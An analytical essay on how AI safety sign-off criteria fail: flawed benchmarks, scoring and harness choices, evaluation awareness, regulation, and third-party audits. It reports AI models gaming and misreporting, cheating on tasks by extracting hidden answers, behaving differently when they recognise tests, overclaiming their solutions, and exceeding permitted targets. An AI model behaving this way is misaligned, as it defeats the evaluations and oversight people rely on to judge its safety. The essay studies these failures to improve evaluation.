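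In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies that had used the model. They set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted answers beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. But their advantage came from ranges that were about twice as informative, and the plain average was somewhat better calibrated. For a sign-off at 95% or 99%, where overconfidence is the main danger, the weighted answers aren't obviously the better choice.

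M's developer could easily write seed questions. Before each test, every evaluator would privately give a range for the result, such as how many of 500 new split requests M will comply with. After a few models, the developer would have dozens of scored forecasts from each evaluator, and the evaluators would have the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary. The scores would be most informative about questions similar to the tests. They would help much less if two evaluators disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate near-term forecasters did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks.

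## How do stated criteria go wrong?

Under the criteria rule, Model M's developer signs once M has passed two tests and the developer has answered two objections. The rule works only if models that meet those conditions are usually safe enough and models that miss them usually aren't. Recent tests of AI systems include examples of both possible errors, in which a model meets the conditions without being safe enough or misses them despite being safe enough.

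### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each from a real bug report, that OpenAI published in August 2024. The model is given the report and the code, and solves the problem if it writes a fix that passes hidden tests. The scores matter for safety because OpenAI tracks this kind of skill under its Preparedness Framework.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that were not in the problem description. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the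 tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model that always wrote correct code but knew nothing about the hidden tests might score only about 84%. If a developer had decided to treat a model as dangerous once it scored 85%, that model might not have set off the warning. When the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, tests that reject correct answers lead to wrongful approvals.

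The audit also found a fault that inflates scores. The problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem statements for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized an option from the software's release notes that the tests required. A developer who trusted such scores could restrict a model for a skill it doesn't have.

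OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). On the lower count, 531 tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks, or 587, must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

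OpenAI's best proposed remedy is to have experienced developers write new problems specifically for testing and keep them private. This is expensive, but it deals with both faults, because the writers can make sure the tests match the description and the answers aren't already on the internet. Auditors should also check problems that models *pass*, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those a model kept failing. That method is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it can easily miss tests that accept bad work.

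### One model, several scores

Even a sound test can give very different results depending on how someone scores it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR got three results:

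| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a developer had promised not to release any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. If the developer had specified METR's standard method, the figure would be 11.3 hours and the developer could release the model. If the developer had written only "as measured by METR", someone would have to choose among the three figures after seeing them.

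The standard method's figure of 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The method makes sense for measuring what a model can do within the rules, but a developer who wants to rule out an ability should be cautious and start from the highest figure. That figure was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. Whoever writes a threshold should therefore specify what happens when reasonable scoring methods disagree this much, and the safest rule is to treat the test as having produced no result.

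The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, which the nonprofit ARC Prize uses to compare AI systems with people. Software called a "harness" passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. Changing the harness made more difference than changing the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

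If the threshold were 80%, Astra would fall below it on one score and above it on the other. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the other score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could get the model to do. Ruling out a capability requires the second kind of score, because users won't limit themselves to the standard harness.

In July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it was. The complaint may well have been justified, but it also served OpenAI's interest in showing how capable its model was. A developer trying to show that a model lacks an ability has the opposite incentive, and may be content with a weak harness. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, which is a good remedy for readers,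 but a criterion used for a safety sign-off also has to name the harness in advance.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked, these scores don't measure how often they think about the question unprompted.

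A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. If a developer had used a low disclosure rate as a criterion, Opus 4.6 would have looked like an improvement, although it was better at recognising tests.

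Suppose M complies with 2 in 1,000 prohibited requests in real use, twice the limit. If it can't recognise tests, it has a 0.25% chance of passing its first test by refusing all 3,000 requests. If it recognises 80% of the requests as tests, always refuses those, and treats the rest as it would in real use, its chance of passing rises to about 30%. If it recognises all of them, it is certain to pass. Whenever M passes, the evaluators see the same 3,000 refusals, and more requests of the same kind would not help them if M recognises every one.

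Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Other results differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. When the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the older findings may not hold for newer models.

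A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. A developer who relied on that test could reject a model that behaves acceptably in real use.

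Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed margin from every score. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of awareness beside each safety result, so that readers know when a pass may not carry over to real use. This is a useful warning, but the comparison M's developer must file under the second objection goes further, because it would show whether behaviour actually differs between the test and real cases. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study would have failed a requirement to show no difference, though perhaps partly because the real cases didn't match the test closely enough.

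Sometimes evaluators should decline to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Igor Ivanov quotes, Apollo therefore thought its tests would provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The model would still have passed a criterion that required only that an outside tester find no egregious misalignment.

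### Narrow tests, old tests and Goodhart's law

A model can pass a sound test honestly and still be dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover. M's two tests missed the split messages for this reason. peralice found something similar on a larger set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, which measured one recognisable kind of dishonesty. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also made false claims about its own solutions, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as often as Opus 5.5.

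OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement on a danger OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about other ways a model might exceed its permission. A developer should say which kinds of overreach the test covers before using it in a sign-off.

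Tests also go out of date as models improve. A developer who set a threshold when the best models scored 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro would have faced models scoring 80.3% eight months later. Anthropic fell back on its staff survey for Opus 4.6 because its tests were saturated. Test environments can become obsolete even if scores stay low. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The simplest remedy is to give each criterion an expiry date, after which it must be checked against current models before anyone uses it for a rule-out again.

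A criterion may also become less reliable when people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose past models that refused more catalogue requests were also safer in use. M's developer needs a perfect score to release M, so it trains M on thousands of blunt requests like those it expects in the catalogue. M's score rises to 100%, but M remains just as vulnerable to split messages. The developer hasn't cheated, but refusals no longer indicate safety as well as they used to.

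A model might meet a stated criterion by learning to hide its misbehaviour, a concern METR raises in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour, and it praised the company for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, because they may only have learned to avoid detection. A criterion such as "fewer than five incidents in internal use" would then become easier to meet but less informative. To prevent this, developers should keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result.

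### Can other people find the mistakes?

The best defence of stated criteria is that people outside the original decision can find these failures and correct them. Anyone who reads the problem about "get_annotation" can see why a correct fix fails. When news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could find out that the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's earlier coverage on this point. If evaluators had said only that they were 95% confident in Astra's abilities, nobody could have found such a mistake in their reasoning.

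This argument is strong, but its defenders can overstate it. A developer can score confident judgments against later events, although it needs many judgments to learn much. Somebody also has to look for the faults in a criterion. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, even though three experts had reviewed each problem at the start. Reviewers approved the Nimrod's safety case although it had hazards still marked "open". Evaluation awareness is even harder to find, because a list of passed tests looks the same whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

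Secret test items are worth having because they make memorised answers less likely. But they prevent outsiders from finding faulty questions, so a body other than the developer should audit the items and publish old ones when it replaces them. Secrecy does less to prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions.

If a threshold can't be changed once it is set, any mistake in it remains. METR's standard method produced a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR didn't trust, and a rule requiring METR to use that figure anyway would have led to a worse decision. Fixing a threshold in advance does stop a developer from moving it to suit the result. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it kept to that when Astra scored 99.9%.

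Developers need a way to change criteria openly. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and published the fault rates that led it to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a grading change that the published scores did not yet include. When a developer publishes its reasons, readers can ask whether the developer would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. If a developer finds a fault in a test only after a model has failed it, the developer should correct the test and run it again rather than treat the failure as a pass.

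### Tests that an unsafe model would fail

Most of these failures come from tests that were not severe in Deborah Mayo's sense. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false, which is also the idea behind Laudan's standards of proof. Adding questions or making the test harder helps only if it makes a false claim more likely to fail. M's 3,000 requests severely test the claim that M rarely complies with the sort of request in the catalogue, provided that M doesn't recognise them as a test. They don't test whether M complies with split messages, because M would have passed however badly it handled those.

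Evaluators can estimate a test's severity by running it on models they know to be unsafe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check that the method exposed it. Outside evaluators would need access to a model's internals to do the same.

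M's developer could make 20 copies of M, weaken their safeguards in different ways until each exceeds the limit, and run the tests on all of them. If the tests catch 19, the estimated chance of catching an unsafe model is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. Suppose the evaluators initially thought there was a 50% chance that M was unsafe, and that a safe model always passes. If M passes, that chance would fall to about 5% using the central estimate, but only to 20% using the bottom of the interval.

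These figures apply to the real M only if its weaknesses resemble those of the copies, and deliberately weakened models may be easier to catch than one whose weaknesses arose by accident. Someone still has to judge which weaknesses to include. But once an evaluator finds a new weakness, the developer can turn it into a check that anyone can repeat. For example, the developer could make a copy of M that is weak only against split messages and run the first test on it. The copy would refuse all 3,000 requests, which would show that the test misses this weakness and has to be changed before the developer relies on it again.

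## What do laws and outside auditors ask for?

The rules that the European Union and American states had adopted by December 2026 mostly let the developer write its own safety policy and decide what evidence it needs. If an outsider checks anything, it is usually whether the developer followed that policy. A developer that sets its own tests can choose ones its model will pass. Lawmakers could prevent this by specifying the evidence every developer must produce, or by having someone independent judge whether the model is safe.

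### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is part of the safety equipment of a regulated product such as a lift. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark.

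For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside "notified body" is involved mainly when the product would have needed one anyway, as many medical devices do, or when the system identifies people biometrically and its provider has not fully applied the official standards. Most high-risk systems will therefore reach the market on the provider's declaration alone.

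The requirements combine stated criteria with judgment. The provider must define metrics and thresholds before testing the system against them, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds. The provider must also reduce the risks until someone judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence for that judgment must be.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but those that don't must show in another way that their systems meet the requirements.

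The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by spring 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, did not open until that October. The committees then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. No provider can use the presumption until the Commission has cited a finished standard. The EU postponed the duties, partly because of this delay. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

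A presumption is only as reliable as the standard it is based on. A quality-management standard mostly concerns how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still build a dangerous system, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Under the Act, if an authority finds that a system meets every requirement but still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the provider to deal with the risk. As in American aviation law, officials can use their judgment to override the list of requirements, but only if they notice the problem.

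### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Model M is a general-purpose assistant, so a different part of the Act covers it. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance, but only meeting a harmonised standard would give it the presumption of conformity.

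The Code goes further towards a standard of evidence than any of the American rules. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it will use these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

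The company must also include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must account for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and users who get around the safeguards.

Suppose M's developer estimates from its tests that M complies with 0.2 in 1,000 prohibited requests, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If earlier models complied three times as often in real use as in tests, the adjusted estimate is 0.6 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but if they complied six times as often, it is 1.2 in 1,000, which is over. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so the developer could choose three or six. The developer would at least have to explain its choice in a document that the Commission's AI Office can read and challenge.

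The Code also calls for independent outsiders to test most of these models with "appropriate" access, which it does not define in detail. The outsiders supply evidence, but the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Three American states and a one-page accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what the developer does about them. The law does not require an audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the idea behind the law is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies get powers to verify their claims. (Two of the report's many contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

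New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule concerned safety itself, though it left courts to define "unreasonable". Later amendments removed the ban.

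Illinois is the first state to require audits. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

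The auditor checks, among other obligations, that the developer follows its own framework. Suppose the framework of M's developer allows release only after the two tests have been run and the two objections answered. The auditor would check that the tests took place and the answers were on file. If the framework instead allowed release whenever three senior managers were confident, the auditor would look for three signatures. The developer could get an equally clean report under either framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not specify how likely such an incident may be or how well a developer must show that it is unlikely.

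California has begun to regulate AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the bills, describes two laws from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. The working groups have yet to write the standards that will determine whether Californian auditors verify safety or only compliance. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a state licensing scheme.

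The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, a one-page document that is also voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The outside assessor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and the company itself decides what is intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes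 that the document names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an outsider must verify |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually nothing before sale; for some systems, that they meet the Act's safety requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Outside evaluators test what most of the riskiest models can do; the company judges the risk |
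| California SB 53 | In force | No audit; the state may check the developer's claims |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, standards still to come | Not yet settled |
| White House accord | Voluntary | That the company's controls work as the company intends |

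One good reason to ask auditors about compliance is that they can establish whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. But evaluators told NPR that their science is still too weak to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. If a law required auditors to certify that a model was safe, they might have to refuse every time or claim more than they knew.

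### How financial auditors say how sure they are

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the most developed of these come from accounting. Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and an auditor who has it gives a positive opinion, such as that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Limited assurance is typical of a quick review of half-year figures. The auditor asks questions, looks for numbers that don't fit, and reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

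For reasonable assurance, the international standards require "sufficient appropriate evidence". Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and an auditor needs more where a serious mistake is more likely. It is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. A bank's letter confirming a company's balance is more reliable when the bank sends it directly to the auditor than when the company supplies a copy, and extra copies from the company would not make up for the lower reliability.

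The standards give no percentage and no minimum number of documents. The auditor uses her professional judgment to decide when she has enough evidence, but she must document her work so that an experienced auditor who had no part in it could understand what she did, what she found and how she reached her conclusion. This is a confidence rule, because the auditor has to be sure, but her evidence must also be of a certain quality. The rule meets a good part of Laudan's objection to the conviction rule, since the auditor must record what entitles her to be confident.

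The comparison between financial auditing and AI auditing is weakest on the criteria auditors use. Accountants check a company's books against accounting rules that someone else wrote. When they give assurance on other subjects, the international standard requires "suitable criteria", which must be neutral, complete enough for the purpose, and precise enough for different auditors to reach similar results. A developer's promise to release models only with "robust safeguards" would not meet these requirements.

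If auditors in Illinois refused to give a conclusion on such vague promises, developers would have to write measurable ones. The auditors may not do this, because auditing standards give little guidance on how to test a language model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessors' methods inconsistent and their results hard to compare.

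### AVERI's four assurance levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues adapted the accountants' idea to AI companies. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits.

Some of the proposal's co-authors work for companies that sell this kind of service. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which offers a certification for AI agents, and one works for UL Solutions, a large testing and certification business. Others work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the AI Underwriting Company also helped fund AVERI, as did employees of leading AI developers.

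| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model from outside, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's workings, logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That her samples are representative and nobody is deceiving her |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | That there is no very sophisticated deception |
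| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including surprise inspections of hardware | Very little |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the developer's word. For example, an auditor at level 1 could send M prohibited requests for three weeks and might well discover the split messages, but she would have to trust the developer's claim that it had searched the training data for copies of the test requests. At level 2, she could examine samples of that data herself and check records of how staff use M for signs that it behaves differently outside tests.

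Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions that become stronger in the same way. At level 1, the auditor reports that in three weeks she found no evidence of a dangerous ability, which accountants would call limited assurance. At level 2, she reports that she repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure.

A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude at level 3, with great confidence, that the company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered level 1 already achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, but thought levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

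The scheme bases confidence on things an outsider can check, such as how long the auditor stayed and what she could access, which is better than relying on her statement that she feels sure. However, nobody has measured how often conclusions at each level are wrong. Level 3 is supposed to mean that a conclusion is "highly likely to be true", but this rests on Brundage and colleagues' judgment of what that much access would reveal.

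### The argument over private certifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators to make sure AI developers achieve outcomes it sets. Developers would choose and pay one of the licensed regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that competition for business would give private regulators a reason to invest in better methods. Clark has an interest in the design, since his company would be among those choosing a regulator.

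Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes voluntary certification. Developers certified by a licensed verification organisation would get partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what companies must do.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl compares such bodies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost its customers at once. Scholl expects AI certifiers to compete in the same way, by being quick and cheap and by requiring no more than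 the government's minimum.

He adds that customers may not push for strictness either. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because her own building might burn. By contrast, a company that buys an AI model may prefer a certifier that doesn't delay new features, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

Supporters can reply that the government would take away a lenient certifier's licence. That threat works only if failures are frequent enough to show up in a certifier's record, and catastrophes are too rare for that. A regulator would need some other way to tell careful certifiers from careless ones, such as repeating a sample of their audits or giving them a model with a known fault.

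Changing who chooses and pays the auditor is a more promising response. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor, and these auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the main limit on particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

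Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to improve certifiers' methods. It does remove competition for customers, but in the second year of the experiment the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, which rewards better work directly. The harder problem is that nobody can remeasure the risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. The method would therefore suit audits of whether a developer ran its tests properly much better than audits of the developer's overall judgment about risk.

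Brundage and colleagues recommend some similar protections, including waiting periods for people who move between companies and their auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

Scholl does not say who should check developers instead. If developers would otherwise keep judging themselves, even a fairly lenient certifier might be an improvement. His criticism is strongest against the protection from lawsuits, because a developer with an undeserved certificate would then have less reason to be careful than one with no certificate.

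Avani Desai (2026) makes the related complaint, in *Schellman CEO*, that the White House accord does not specify who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but the accord does omit these details.

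### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have begun to let outsiders work in their offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved in, with roughly the same access as its own risk evaluators. A week later, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish.

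METR's terms are quite good. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive. Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models are generally off limits. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way banking regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

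Other evaluators get less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports at first. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

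More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on their findings. They should be able to speak to the board and to staff in private, have the same access as a senior employee, and keep their funding even if their findings are unwelcome. Many of the signatories, including Freedman, Brundage and a co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, run organisations that could do this work.

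Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, may not meet the first of these conditions. Its parent company is Accenture, a consultancy that has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture earns more if customers trust the model that Faculty assesses, however scrupulous Faculty's staff may be.

The agreements OpenAI made in November are narrower than METR's with Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo Research, for example, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. No American law requires an auditor to examine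 claims like these, which are about safety itself.

Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A financial auditor has a stricter duty. If a client withholds evidence that could change the result, the auditor must qualify her opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, refuse to give one.

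## Can criteria say when confidence is justified?

A stated criterion can be a test score, but it can also be a condition on the argument behind an evaluator's confidence, for example that someone has searched the argument for flaws and the developer has answered each one in writing. M's evaluators would then have to be confident for reasons that others can check. The most developed attempt at this is Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging safety cases created by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Bloomfield worked on how to assess the software for the Sizewell B reactor, and Rushby had defended safety cases against Leveson's charge of confirmation bias.

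### From a test result to a safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is something people have observed or measured. An argument explains why a claim follows from the evidence or from smaller claims. The method allows only five kinds of step, which a case for Model M could use as follows:

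- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "M is safe enough" becomes "M with its safeguards complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the prohibited requests that users send".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as requests that users send in one message and requests that they split over several.
- Calculation works out one figure from others, such as M's overall compliance rate from its rate for each kind of request.
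- Evidence incorporation records what someone measured, for example that M refused all 3,000 requests from the catalogue.
- Substitution moves from one claim to another that it supports. Here it leads from M's refusals in the test to a claim about how M will treat real users who send a request in one message.

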